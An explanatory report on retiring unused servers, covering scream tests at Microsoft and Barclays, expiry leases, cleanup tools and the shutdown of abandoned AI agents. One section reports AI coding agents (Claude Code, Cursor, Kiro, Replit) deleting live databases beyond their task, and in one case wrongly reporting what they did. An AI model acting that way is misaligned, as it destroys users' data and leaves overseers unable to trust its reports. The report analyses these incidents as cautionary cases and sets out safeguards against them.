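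InfluxData's *Product and feature end-of-life procedures* now call for an outage of up to 24 hours at least 30 days before the company removes a service. After disabling the service, the company waits at least another 30 days before taking it down. A one-day outage suits a service that receives data around the clock, but it would usually not affect a program that connects once a quarter.

### What has to be ready first

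Before the first interruption, staff need a tested way to bring the machine back. *Decommissioning assets*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends testing at least the key parts of the recovery plan in advance, and backing up firewall rules, configuration data and network diagrams along with the files. If an old machine may not restart, staff should disconnect it from the network but leave it running.

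Users need to know whom to call, and the person who answers needs a list of the machines that are off. Otherwise the help desk may spend hours looking for a fault when colleagues switched the machine off on purpose.

Staff also need a list of exceptions. Microsoft's list covered disaster-recovery servers and inactive cluster nodes, which are spare machines that take over when another in their group fails. Each entry should give a reason and the name of someone who can confirm it, or the list will fill up with servers that teams are hoarding.

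### Microsoft's four weeks

The most useful published results come from a program Microsoft described in 2015. Its IT department took servers that its monitoring had classed as "cold" or "frozen" and put them through four stages, each usually lasting a week.

| Week | What IT did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Showed anyone who logged in a window asking them to contact the IT department |
| 2 | Made the server restart every four hours |
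| 3 | Disabled all its services, so that nobody could use it |
| 4 | Asked for permission to decommission it |

Staff could start or reverse a stage quickly by moving the server to a different group in the directory software that controls settings on Windows machines.

In seven months, the program processed 15,000 servers and had a 98 percent response rate within 30 days. Microsoft decommissioned 7,000 servers and moved more than 6,000 to its Azure cloud. In a case study that also served to promote Azure, Microsoft put the savings at over $30 million a year. If that covers both groups, it comes to about $2,300 per server, close to Uptime's old estimate of $2,500.

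At a 98 percent response rate, only about 300 of the 15,000 servers drew no response. If all 7,000 decommissioned servers had gone through the test, at least 6,700 had an owner who responded and still lost or gave up the machine. The test seems to have worked mainly as a way of finding owners, and Microsoft seldom had to judge a server solely on the fact that no one responded.

Microsoft does not state how many of the 7,000 came from the 15,000, at which stage most owners responded, or who gave permission when no owner responded. Its engineers later recalled in *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* that they often did not know who owned a server, which also suggests that finding owners was a large part of the job. Pete Apple, who helped develop the test, had expected to find only a few unused machines, but they made up about 15 percent of the total.

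The second stage seems the weakest part of the design. People who use a server that restarts every four hours may simply conclude it is unreliable, and an old machine may not survive the restarts.

### Barclays' three weekends

Barclays started decommissioning servers around 2009, after it bought the North American business of Lehman Brothers and was left with duplicate systems. At first, shutting down one database server could take up to a dozen change tickets in no particular order, so the storage team might remove the disks before the database team had finished with them. The bank then began using software that put the steps in a fixed order. Database administrators went first, followed by the storage team, the operating system team and finally the people who did the physical work.

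Barclays spread the shutdown of a server over three weekends, as Thibodeau describes. On the first, staff checked that the server was in its recorded location. On the second, an automated workflow shut it down, and on the third, staff took it out of the rack. Two employees managed the removals full time. Barclays made some mistakes early on, but its results improved as staff repeated the procedure.

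The bank removed 5,515 servers in 2012 and 9,124 in 2013. Mission Critical reports that the 2013 servers had drawn about 2.5 megawatts and would have filled 588 racks, and that keeping them would have added about $4.5 million to the power bill. According to CIO Australia's *EPA urges efficiency many data centers still far from it*, they made up 12 to 17 percent of the bank's servers.

Some of these machines were still in use. Barclays was also moving work from old servers to fewer, more powerful ones. Sun Life, which reported more detail, removed 441 servers in 2013. It replaced 54 of them with newer models, turned 75 into virtual machines, and removed the other 312 without replacing them.

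Barclays' schedule left only a week between shutdown and removal. That may be plenty for a server whose users have already moved to a new system, but it is a short time to find out whether anyone still needs a server whose purpose nobody can explain.

### Other versions

At the last two companies where Hess, a longtime system administrator, did this work, the process took about 30 days. The companies sent notices, then disconnected the server from the network for two weeks but left it running. Hess writes that similar procedures elsewhere add another two weeks with the server powered off but still in its rack. According to Heslin, TD Bank unplugged the network cables of servers whose owners it could not find and waited to see who called.

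In the weeks and months before they shut down an internal system, teams at Google often announce a series of planned outages, each longer than the last. The outages often reveal dependencies that nobody knew about, and the affected teams then have time to move off the system or negotiate a later shutdown date.

Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes software that does something similar for unused types of data, such as tables in a database. It looks for any code that refers to the data and any program that reads it, ignoring backups. If it finds neither, it files a ticket with the responsible team. Unless someone objects, it blocks all access, so that any program that tries to use the data gets an error, and deletes the data after a further wait. In a year it removed 12.8 million types of data.

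Meta can treat silence as consent because it has good evidence before the test begins. Its software will not delete data if any code refers to it, even code that no longer runs. An organization whose flags are wrong one time in five needs to get more of its evidence from the test.

### How long to wait

A lack of complaints is evidence that a machine is unused only if anyone who relies on it would have tried to use it during the test. In the running example, 20 machines are in use. Suppose people use 14 of them every week, four once a quarter and two once a year, and complain the first time they find a machine off.

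If somebody uses a machine every T days and the test starts on a random day, the chance that nobody has needed it after t days is 1 − t/T, for t up to T. After 14 days, the users of all 14 weekly machines have complained. On average, 4 × (1 − 14/91), or about 3.4, of the quarterly machines have drawn no complaints, along with 2 × (1 − 14/365), or about 1.9, of the yearly ones. So about 5.3 of the 85.3 machines without complaints, or 6 percent, are in use.

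| Days off | Weekly machines undiscovered | Quarterly | Yearly | Share of remaining machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20% |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 14 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6% |
| 30 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first week. Extending the test from two weeks to a month barely helps, because a month is too short to catch most quarterly users.

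The 6 percent after 14 days is already below the 13 percent limit for permanent removal, so by that rule staff could remove the remaining machines after two weeks. But that limit assumes that each removal saves $2,500 a year. With savings as small as Barclays' in 2012, the limit would be about 4 percent, and the test would have to last about seven weeks. With Sun Life's savings, it would have to last more than four months.

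The limit also compares removal only with leaving the machine on, but staff could instead keep it off and wait longer. Uptime's $2,500 estimate includes $2,000 for licenses and maintenance, which the organization may keep paying while the machine is off. For the 80 unused machines, those payments would total about $440 a day.

Waiting another day also has a benefit, because a needed machine costs $2,000 instead of $50,000 if someone discovers the need before it is removed. Between the second week and the end of the third month, an extra day prevents about $2,400 in losses on average. After that, only machines needed once a year are left to find, and an extra day prevents about $260. In this example, the best time to remove the machines is after about three months, even though two weeks would satisfy the 13 percent rule. A virtual machine that is off costs little more than its disk space,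 so keeping one for a full year can make sense.

Staff can shorten the test by choosing the dates well. If all four quarterly machines do their work at the end of the quarter, a two-week test that includes those days will find all of them, and only about 2 percent of the remaining machines will be in use. A test starting on a random date would take 100 days to do as well. But the accountants would lose their server while closing the books, and such a mistake may cost far more than $2,000.

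### When the test misleads

The calculation depends on users noticing the shutdown and complaining to the right people. In the InfluxData forum thread *Getting weird results from GCP europe-west1*, one customer found some data missing one day and got no data the next. Others in the thread had not known the company was closing the service. They worked out the cause because several of them were publicly comparing what they had seen. A sales analyst who finds a report empty may assume there were no sales, or may complain to the team that wrote the report.

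Programs can also hide a shutdown. Some retry failed connections, so an hour's interruption may go unnoticed. Others skip a source they cannot reach and continue with incomplete data. It helps if the disabled machine, or another one at its address, returns an error that names a contact, because pulling the cable gives users no explanation.

The test still works when users don't report every failure. If they report 80 percent of the failures they run into, the share of remaining machines in use after 100 days rises only from about 2 percent to 3 percent, because people who use a machine every week have many chances to complain.

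Standby systems are a more serious problem. If five of the 14 weekly machines in the example had been standbys missing from the exceptions list, about 7 percent of the remaining machines would still be needed after 100 days, and waiting longer would not reveal those five. Staff can check the disaster plan and ask the people who run the main systems which machines they would fall back on. If the organization holds disaster drills, it could also schedule one while the suspect machines are off.

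The test also produces complaints about machines that nobody needs. Someone may check a status page every morning out of habit, or a monitoring program may raise an alarm because it can't reach the server. Engineers at Google have resisted the removal of obsolete code with objections like "I like this code!" Hess sometimes had to reconnect a server for somebody who needed only a file from it, and then started the process again.

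If a user complains, it is sensible to restore the machine before questioning them. Even if the machine is not needed, the organization can now record in its inventory someone who is willing to discuss it.

### Removing the machine

After the waiting period, staff begin the steps they cannot undo. First they decide which data to keep, for legal reasons or because someone may want it later, and copy it elsewhere. Red Hat recommends testing that copy before wiping the drives, so that nobody discovers six months later that the backup failed.

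Deleting the files is not enough, because their contents usually stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The current US guideline, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as making data infeasible to recover with a given level of effort. A drive of payroll records therefore needs more thorough sanitization than a drive of public web pages. On an encrypted drive, staff can destroy the key instead of overwriting all the data. NIST, the US standards agency that published the guideline, explains in a summary also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that the 2025 version concentrates on setting up organization-wide wiping programs and leaves most technical details to other standards.

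According to NCSC's *Secure sanitisation storage media*, drives are at greater risk once they leave the data center, because different people handle them. Unwiped drives in an unlocked storeroom could be a greater security risk than the server they came from. NCSC advises storing equipment securely until staff have dealt with it, and getting evidence, usually a certificate, from any contractor who destroys it.

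The machine also has entries in other systems. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's *How to Decommission a Server* requires ticket numbers showing that staff have stopped the server's backups and dealt with its firewall rules and directory entries. If a firewall rule stays in place after the machine has gone, the next machine to receive its address may get access it should not have. The UK Government's *Retiring service components securely* also lists user access and internet domains. If the regulator's allegations are right, a leftover domain was expensive for Optus.

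Staff can then reclaim the network address and the ports on network and storage equipment. Barclays freed more than 20,000 network ports and 3,000 storage ports in 2013, or about two network ports per server. Someone also has to cancel the maintenance contract and either cancel the software licenses or reassign them to another machine. Otherwise the organization saves only the cost of electricity, which is $500 of the $2,500 in Uptime's estimate.

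Under Dartmouth College's *Decommissioning, Relocating, or Repurposing Servers in the Data Center*, staff attach a red tag to the server with the date, the ticket number and the name of the person who requested the removal. A coordinator removes and wipes the drives, disconnects the cables and updates the inventory before closing the ticket. Marking the inventory entry as retired is better than deleting it, because a forgotten program may fail months later and somebody will want to know what used to be at the server's address.

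A machine can easily get stuck between the shutdown and these last steps, because once it is off and nobody has complained, the several teams responsible for the remaining work have more urgent things to do. The person who approved the shutdown may also be reluctant to approve the removal because, unlike the shutdown, it can't be reversed. Neither Microsoft nor Barclays reports how many machines got stuck this way.

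A machine that has been switched off but not removed is also harder to find than a running one, because it no longer answers network scans or draws much power. Its drives still hold data, and if someone switches it back on years later, it will lack the security patches released since.

Google has found that removal projects are unlikely to make much progress unless somebody is explicitly assigned to finish them. This is probably one reason Barclays' two full-time employees were worth paying for. A deadline also helps. At the University of Tennessee, staff who aren't ready to delete a virtual machine can send it to a "VM graveyard" for 30 days. Other organizations could put the removal date in the original change ticket, so one approval covers both the shutdown and the removal unless somebody objects in between.

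## Keeping unused machines from building up again

Unused machines build up again after a clean-up because staff keep starting servers and projects keep ending. Pete Apple of Microsoft recalls that the company expected its clean-up to be "a one-time event" but had to keep repeating it. At the four sites where the share of comatose servers fell from 34 to 8 percent, no one seems to have checked whether it stayed that low.

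### Expiry dates

A server normally runs until somebody switches it off, but one with an expiry date stops on that date unless somebody renews it. If the owner has left, has forgotten the server or ignores the reminders, it shuts down without anybody having to measure its activity or trace its owner. Renewing it is left to whoever still needs it, and that person has a reason to do so. The drawback is that a needed server also stops if its owner misses the reminders.

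The physics laboratory CERN sets expiry dates for virtual machines in its staff's personal projects. According to CERN's *VM Expiration*, each machine gets a 180-day lease, which the owner can extend repeatedly by another 180 days. CERN sends several reminders. If the owner does nothing, CERN stops and locks the machine, then deletes it shortly afterwards.

Users can get around an expiration date by setting it to 2099. OpenStack in Production (2018), a blog about CERN's cloud, describes a program that sets a reasonable date when users have deleted theirs or moved it far into the future. It also gives a date to any new machine that lacks one. Machines that were already running need dates too, or they will never expire. OpenNebula describes Berta, a tool from the Czech academic network CESNET that schedules an end for every running virtual machine, for example three months ahead.

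Organizations differ in what they do when a machine expires. According to GRNET's *Why was my VM deleted?*, machines on the Greek research network's cloud last six months, after which GRNET deletes them permanently. TUKE, the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia, switches a machine off after 90 days but keeps it for another 90 before deleting it, and the owner can still extend the lease while it is off. This staged shutdown is much safer because an owner who missed every email can still notice that the machine is down and get it back.

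### How long the term should be

A short term removes unused machines sooner but gives owners more chances to miss a renewal. Suppose an organization has 1,000 needed machines, and another 100 become unused each year. Owners of needed machines miss 2 percent of renewals, and each miss costs $2,000, the earlier figure for a reversible mistake. Owners of unused machines never renew, so a machine that becomes unused at a random moment runs for another half term on average, at a cost of $2,500 a year.

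| Term | Needed machines stopped per year | Cost of those mistakes | Cost of running unused machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 81 | $162,000 | $31,000 | $193,000 |
| 180 days | 41 | $81,000 | $62,000 | $143,000 |
| 360 days | 20 | $41,000 | $123,000 | $164,000 |

In this example, CERN's 180-day term is the best of the three. With Sun Life's savings of about $270 a year per server, the 360-day term would be cheapest, as it probably would be for most virtual machines.

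Better reminders help however long the term is. MetaCentrum, a Czech computing service for researchers, requires owners to confirm every three months that they still want a machine, and emails them three weeks before it expires, according to its *Virtual Machine Expiration*. Three weeks is long enough to cover most vacations. But the email goes only to the owner, and MetaCentrum advises people to check their spam folders. If the email also went to the owner's team, a colleague would sometimes see it when the owner didn't.

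### When the owner has left

Reminders to someone who has left will go unanswered, which is fine for a forgotten test machine but not for one that colleagues rely on. According to CERN's *Project lifecycle*, when someone leaves, CERN automatically assigns their shared projects to their supervisor. It leaves their personal project alone for three months, then stops its machines and closes access. The Czech research infrastructure e-INFRA CZ allows administrators to deactivate a user's personal machines seven days after the user's membership expires.

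CERN's rule gives every shared project a current owner without anyone having to search for one. A supervisor who becomes the owner this way has the authority to end the project but may not know what its machines do. The 180-day lease does not force the supervisor to find out, because it covers only personal projects, where a mistaken shutdown would probably do the least harm. Unused machines can therefore still pile up in shared projects.

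### Renewing out of habit

An expiry date achieves little if owners renew without thinking. Let T be the term and r the probability that the owner of an unused machine renews it each time. The machine runs for half a term on average before the first renewal is due, and the owner then renews it r / (1 − r) times on average. So the expected time it runs unused is

T/2 + T × r / (1 − r).

With a 180-day term, an unused machine keeps running for 90 days on average if its owner never renews it. The average rises to 270 days if owners renew unused machines half the time, and to 1,710 days, or more than four and a half years, if they renew them 90 percent of the time.

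Shortening the term may not help. A 90-day term would halve the average of 1,710 days if owners still renewed 90 percent of the time. But owners who get more reminders may pay less attention to each, and if they renewed 95 percent of the time, the average would be 1,755 days.

Renewal would probably work better if it required an answer that somebody can check, such as who last used the machine and for what. People asked this about every machine would get annoyed and invent answers, so an organization could allow one-click renewal for clearly busy machines and ask for an explanation only for those with little activity. MetaCentrum already uses its reminders to suggest that researchers consider their recent work and register any publications that acknowledge the service. The suggestion is meant to get credit for the service, but a researcher with nothing to register may also realize that the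 machine is idle.

There seem to be no published figures on how many unused machines expiry dates have removed, how many needed ones they have stopped, or how often people renew out of habit. The case for expiry dates rests on the reasoning above and on the fact that several research clouds have adopted them. Those clouds mostly serve individual researchers, who can tolerate an interruption better than a payroll department can.

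### Janitor Monkey and Poncho

*The Netflix Simian Army* (Izrailevsky and Tseitlin, 2011) introduced Janitor Monkey, one of a family of tools for Netflix's rented Amazon cloud. It marked resources that its rules classed as unused, told the owner, and deleted them after a wait, steps that Computerworld lists as "mark, notify, delete". As with an expiry date, a resource was deleted if its owner did not respond, but this applied only to resources the rules had flagged.

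Netflix's cleanup tool, Janitor Monkey, deleted more than 5,000 resources in a year, according to Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013). These resources could be disks as well as machines, so the figure can't be compared with counts of servers. Kim and colleagues criticize the tool for ignoring dependencies and for relying on how long a resource has gone unused, because operators can hardly predict when someone will need it again.

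Netflix has since retired the whole Simian Army and names Swabbie as Janitor Monkey's replacement. In the discussion thread *Why did Netflix retire the Simian Army project?* (Kim, 2019), Ed Bukoski answered that all software has a lifecycle. Netflix warns that probably nobody can answer support questions about the old tools, so any company still running Janitor Monkey has an unmaintained program with permission to delete its resources.

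Swabbie keeps the same steps but checks each resource again just before deletion and removes the mark if it no longer qualifies. Owners can also opt out. One of Netflix's example rules marks server groups that have no machines and have been disabled for more than 45 days. This is much stronger evidence of disuse than low activity, since nobody can be using a machine in an empty group. But the rule misses unused machines that are still running.

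*Poncho* (Devoid, Desai and Hochstein, 2013) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the US in which owners stated in advance when operators could stop their virtual machines. The system was for private clouds that were nearly full, where operators needed to shut some machines down and had no good way to ask whose work could wait. Owners attached notes to each machine to give the conditions for restarting it, allow operators to terminate it after a certain number of hours, or request a copy of its disk before termination.

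Poncho collects information while the owner is still around and knows what the machine is for. But owners have to write notes for every machine, and Kim and colleagues object that they must also revise them whenever a machine's purpose changes. Notes are least likely to be current for machines whose projects have ended. Argonne National Laboratory reported positive early feedback from its cloud's largest users, one of whom used Poncho to formalize informal arrangements. These users had a lot to gain from cooperating with the operators, unlike someone who has forgotten a single test machine. Poncho appears to have had no direct successor.

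### Microsoft's current reviews

Microsoft now reviews its machines about every six months, asking who still uses each one and whether to shut it down or move it. It also runs automated queries to find resources in its Azure cloud that look unused. An internal tool then assigns developers tasks based on the results, each with a link to the page where they can remove the resource. Microsoft schedules some test machines to run only on the few days a month they are needed.

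In a pilot, one finance software group removed 233 resources used by 17 services, saving more than $15,000 a month. That is about $770 a year per resource, close to what Barclays saved per server. Apple also says that compute costs are down 15 to 20 percent, depending on the part of the company.

This is Microsoft's own account, and it promotes the Azure tools that the reviews rely on. Microsoft gives no baseline or period for the 15 to 20 percent figure, which probably includes savings from moving work to smaller machines as well as from removing unused ones. Microsoft also does not explain what happens when a developer ignores a task. If the machine keeps running, the reviews depend on owners responding, as any other request does, although a task with a link is easy to complete.

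### Charges, purchase controls and removal staff

Expiry dates and reviews work better if teams have a reason to give machines up, and the most direct one is a charge for what they run. The team in the earlier hoarding example kept an old server to avoid an expected loss of $400 over three years, so a charge of $12 a month, or $432 over the same period, would change its decision. Kim and colleagues argue that people who rent machines from a public cloud see the cost of leaving them on more directly than employees who use their company's own cloud.

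That is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and unused machines are evidently common in public clouds too. A charge has little effect if it goes unnoticed in a department's large bill or if nobody reading the bill recognizes the machine. Barclays' results cannot show what charging would do alone, because its cost-awareness campaign ran at the same time as reversible shutdowns.

Rocco Alonzi says in Heslin that Sun Life tried to control purchases by routing all new hardware through its data center group. The group checked that each server belonged to a project and hadn't arrived just "because the vendor was having a fire sale", though it did not decide what departments bought. It questioned purchases more closely when no new project or growth explained them. This gives every server a recorded purpose from the start, which makes the server easier to trace later.

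Alonzi gives no before-and-after figures. Purchase controls also miss virtual machines, and they can encourage hoarding if they make teams wait longer for servers. If an approval added 10 days to the four-day wait in the hoarding example, the team's expected loss from giving up its server would rise from $400 to $1,400, and the monthly charge needed to offset that loss would rise from about $12 to $39.

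Paying people to remove unused machines is the measure with the best evidence. Barclays had two full-time employees doing this, Sun Life had a contractor, and TD Bank had a team that removed 2,941 units over five years, including 513 in 2012. These companies were finalists or winners in a contest, so their results show what a determined program can do rather than what is typical. Removal staff also don't stop more servers from falling out of use. AOL's first winning entry covered the removal of nearly 10,000 servers, and the company removed another 8,253 in 2012. This could mean that it had a huge backlog, was replacing old hardware, or kept accumulating new unused servers.

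An organization that can adopt only one of these measures should probably start with the staff, because somebody has to handle the machines that charges and expiry dates identify. Purchase controls seem the weakest measure because so many machines are now virtual.

### When automatic cleanup deletes the wrong thing

Automating the removal saves staff time, but a mistake can then destroy a live system before anyone notices. This happened on May 24, 2023, to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software developers, in southern Brazil. Its engineers sometimes copy a database to investigate a problem, and a daily job deletes the old copies. Data Center Dynamics, citing Microsoft's account, reports that a routine code update replaced the command that deletes a database with one that deletes the server hosting it. When the job found an old copy, it deleted the server and all 17 live databases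 on it.

Microsoft had run the new code internally without trouble, and the error appeared only when the code reached an environment with a copy old enough to delete. Microsoft noticed the outage within 20 minutes, but it lasted more than 10 hours, partly because Microsoft had to copy some databases to a paired region and partly because the web servers kept restarting. Microsoft lost no data. According to WinBuzzer (2023), it responded with a more realistic deletion test, locks on important resources and separate servers for the copies.

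The job correctly identified the old copy as unneeded, so better detection of unused databases would not have helped, just as it would not have helped Atlassian. A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped either, since the job made only one. Keeping the copies on their own server would have made the same typo nearly harmless.

AI tools have since deleted live systems too. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, describes the case closest to ordinary cleanup in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". The mistake developed in four steps.

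1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets.
3. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
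4. It then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list, on the grounds that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually.

The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later. The state file, which is an inventory, caused trouble first because it was missing and then because the agent used the wrong version.

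Grigorev had put the new website in the same setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Charging people for machines can evidently encourage false economies as well as real savings.

The other cases did not start as cleanup. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports 30 hours of disruption. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Railway's explanation, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a credential on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. People who deleted a database through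 Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

Amazon disputes the cause of a similar incident in December 2025. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames an employee's misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both explanations can be true, because a tool can delete a live system only if someone has given it permission. The service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to see what their machines cost, and Amazon says the interruption affected one of its 39 regions. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

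In July 2025, a Replit coding tool wiped a database and gave its user a wrong account of the deletion. The user told Fortune (2025) that they should have challenged that account. Nobody knows how many cleanups AI tools complete without incident, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether the tools make more mistakes than people or ordinary scripts.

Narrow permissions, a delay before permanent deletion, and backups that the same command cannot delete would each have prevented or limited the damage in at least one of these cases. Grigorev has added independent backups and a nightly test that restores one of them. He also no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands, and he reviews each plan himself. Human approval alone is a weaker safeguard, because he saw the agent propose the destructive command and thought it "looked logical". To catch the mistake, he would have needed to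 see the list of what the command would delete.

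## Shutting down an ownerless AI agent inside an organization

Suppose a sales coordinator built an AI agent to answer customers' questions about their orders. It reads a shared mailbox, updates customer records and sends replies. The coordinator left eight months ago, and an administrator reviewing accounts has just noticed that the agent is still running. The agent is abandoned, meaning that it still runs but nobody directs it or is responsible for it. The administrator has to take the same steps as with an unused server, but some obstacles are smaller and others are larger.

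### Noticing the agent

Finding an ownerless AI agent takes some luck, because a network scan lists machines rather than agents, and the agent may run on another company's platform. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that agents often arrive as a plugin, a quick internal script or a feature that someone turns on in software the company already rents. They can therefore bypass purchasing and IT approval. The paper argues that an agent nobody formally registered "is unlikely to be formally retired."

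In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about AI agents in their organizations (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Over the previous year, 82 percent had discovered at least one previously unknown agent, and 41 percent said this had happened several times. Yet 68 percent were highly confident that they could see the agents they had. Because 82 and 68 percent add up to 150 percent, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

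The two answers can both be true. A company that searches hard will discover more agents, and it may be right to think it now sees most of them. The Alliance's headline, that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, overstates the result, because an agent that IT has discovered is no longer unknown. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and managing agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

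The answers about retirement are more relevant to the sales coordinator's agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59 percent of organizations clearly document what their agents are for, but only 21 percent have a formal process for retiring them, and 19 percent are highly confident that they retire agents fully.

These figures don't measure how many agents people noticed but left running. A formal process can leave a shutdown request in a queue for a year, and a company can switch an agent off the day it finds it without one. The survey also counts organizations rather than agents, so a firm that found one ownerless agent counts the same as a firm that found 500.

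### Working out whether anyone needs it

An unused server usually shows at least some signs of being idle, but an abandoned agent can look as busy as ever, so its activity doesn't show that anyone needs its work. For example, an agent that answers a mailbox will respond to whatever arrives. If customers moved to a new ordering website six months ago, the agent may still be replying to advertisements and automatic notices and updating records that nobody opens.

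In other ways, though, an agent is easier to investigate than a server. Its builder usually wrote its instructions in ordinary language, so the administrator can read what the coordinator wanted it to do. The developers Robillard interviewed often lacked this information about old programs. The mailbox also holds copies of the agent's messages, which show who its users are. The administrator could check how many of the last 100 replies went to real customers and ask a few salespeople whether they use the updated records. The administrator would probably learn more from an afternoon of these checks than from six months of processor readings.

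The instructions describe what the coordinator wanted at the time, so they can't show whether anyone still wants it. The list of recipients may also be incomplete. A record that no person opens could still be the input to another agent, such as one that schedules deliveries.

### Who can stop it

Like the sales-report server described earlier, the agent could easily have nobody with the authority to shut it down. IT runs the mailbox, finance pays for the AI service, and the sales department receives updated records, but the coordinator never handed the agent over to anyone.

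The Alliance's second survey, also from January 2026, asked 228 IT and security professionals about agents' access to other systems. Aembit, which sells software for managing that access, paid for the survey and helped write it. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 28 percent said the security team leads on agents' identity and access, 21 percent said development or engineering, and 19 percent said IT. Only 9 percent named the specialist identity management team.

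The Alliance takes this to mean that no single team owns the problem, but the answers come from different organizations, each of which could have one team clearly in charge. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives better evidence of confusion, reporting that 15 percent of respondents did not know who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. Even a security team with full control of an agent's access may not know whether the sales department still needs the agent.

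The account an agent uses strongly affects what happens when its builder leaves. The percentages in this table come from the second survey and add up to more than 100 because many organizations use several kinds of account. The other two columns describe what one would normally expect.

| Account the agent uses | Organizations | When the builder leaves | What disabling the account stops |
|---|---|---|---|
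| An application's account | 52% | The agent keeps running | The agent and the rest of the application |
| A shared service account | 43% | The agent keeps running | Every program that uses the account |
| Its own account | 36% | The agent keeps running | Only the agent |
| A person's account | 31% | The agent should stop when IT closes the account | Everything that person does with it |

If the agent had used the coordinator's account, it would probably have stopped eight months ago, when the coordinator's job ended and IT closed the account. Letting an agent use a person's account is still bad practice in most respects, because the logs can't show whether the person or the agent took an action.

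An agent is hardest to shut down when it shares an account with other processes. If it logs in with the same account as the payroll export and the nightly backup, disabling that account could cause the kind of outage that makes people afraid to switch off servers. The administrator would first have to give the agent its own account or find another way to stop it.

Microsoft tries to solve the ownership problem in Entra, its system for managing accounts and logins, by separating two roles. An agent's owner handles the technical work, while the sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides when to retire it. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor for each agent. If the sponsor leaves the organization, Entra automatically passes the role to the sponsor's manager, much as CERN does with shared projects.

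Under this system, the coordinator's manager would have become the sponsor eight months ago and could now approve the shutdown, which is an improvement on the server case. But the manager may still know nothing about the agent, and a manager who has inherited 30 agents probably won't study each one. A sponsor who changes jobs inside the company can also stop keeping track of an agent. Microsoft offers automatic emails that tell the manager and any other sponsors about such a move, but an administrator has to set them up.

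A sponsor can disable an agent without technical help, but only an owner or administrator can switch it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, a website that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation. The restriction makes sense for security, but it could make sponsors more hesitant to disable an agent if they would have to ask another department to undo a mistake. At Barclays, shutdowns were easier to approve when they were reversible.

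### Adding harm to the decision

The decision rule for servers weighs the saving from switching off an unneeded machine against the cost of switching off a needed one. A forgotten server can expose a company to attackers, but an agent left running can also do harm through its own actions. It might quote a customer an old price, send one customer's details to another, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

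Let H be the expected harm from leaving the agent on for a year, S the yearly saving from stopping it, L the cost of stopping it by mistake, and p the probability that someone needs it. If someone does, staff will switch it back on and the risk of harm will return. H therefore counts, like S, only when nobody needs the agent, and stopping it pays on average if

p < (S + H) / (S + H + L).

Suppose the agent costs $1,200 a year to run and a mistaken pause costs $2,000. The administrator has seen some real customers among the recipients of the agent's messages and puts the chance that someone needs the agent at 50 percent. Ignoring any harm the agent might do, the administrator should pause it only if that chance is below 1,200 / 3,200, or 38 percent, so the agent should stay on.

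Now suppose the agent sends 10,000 messages a year and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs $300. Those mistakes add $3,000 to H, and a 1 percent chance of an attack that uses the agent to do $200,000 of damage adds another $2,000. With H at $5,000, the limit rises to 6,200 / 8,200, or 76 percent, and the administrator should pause the agent.

These amounts are invented, but the conclusion holds even if the expected harm is small. When p is 50 percent, stopping the agent is the better choice if S + H exceeds L, so any expected harm above $800 a year would be enough here.

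The cost of a mistake matters more. If the mailbox is the only way for customers to report a missing delivery, and nobody reads it while the agent is off, a mistaken pause might cost $20,000. The limit would then drop to 24 percent, and under the rule it would be better to leave the agent on. Someone in sales can easily prevent this problem by reading the mailbox during the pause. People can often take over an agent's work for a week, which is rarely possible with a database server.

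The administrator can also use the rule to judge how urgent the decision is. At $6,200 a year, waiting a week costs about $120, so there is time to ask around first. The danger is that a week's delay becomes another eight months. But if the sent messages show that the agent is quoting last year's prices in one reply out of 20, the mistakes cost nearly $3,000 a week, and the administrator should pause it immediately, before asking around.

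Published figures are little help in estimating H. In the first survey, 65 percent of organizations reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, but estimating the risk per agent would also require knowing how many agents each organization ran. All of the roughly 270 organizations that had an incident also reported some damage to the business. It is hard to believe that none of them had a harmless incident, so respondents probably used "incident" only for events that had hurt them.

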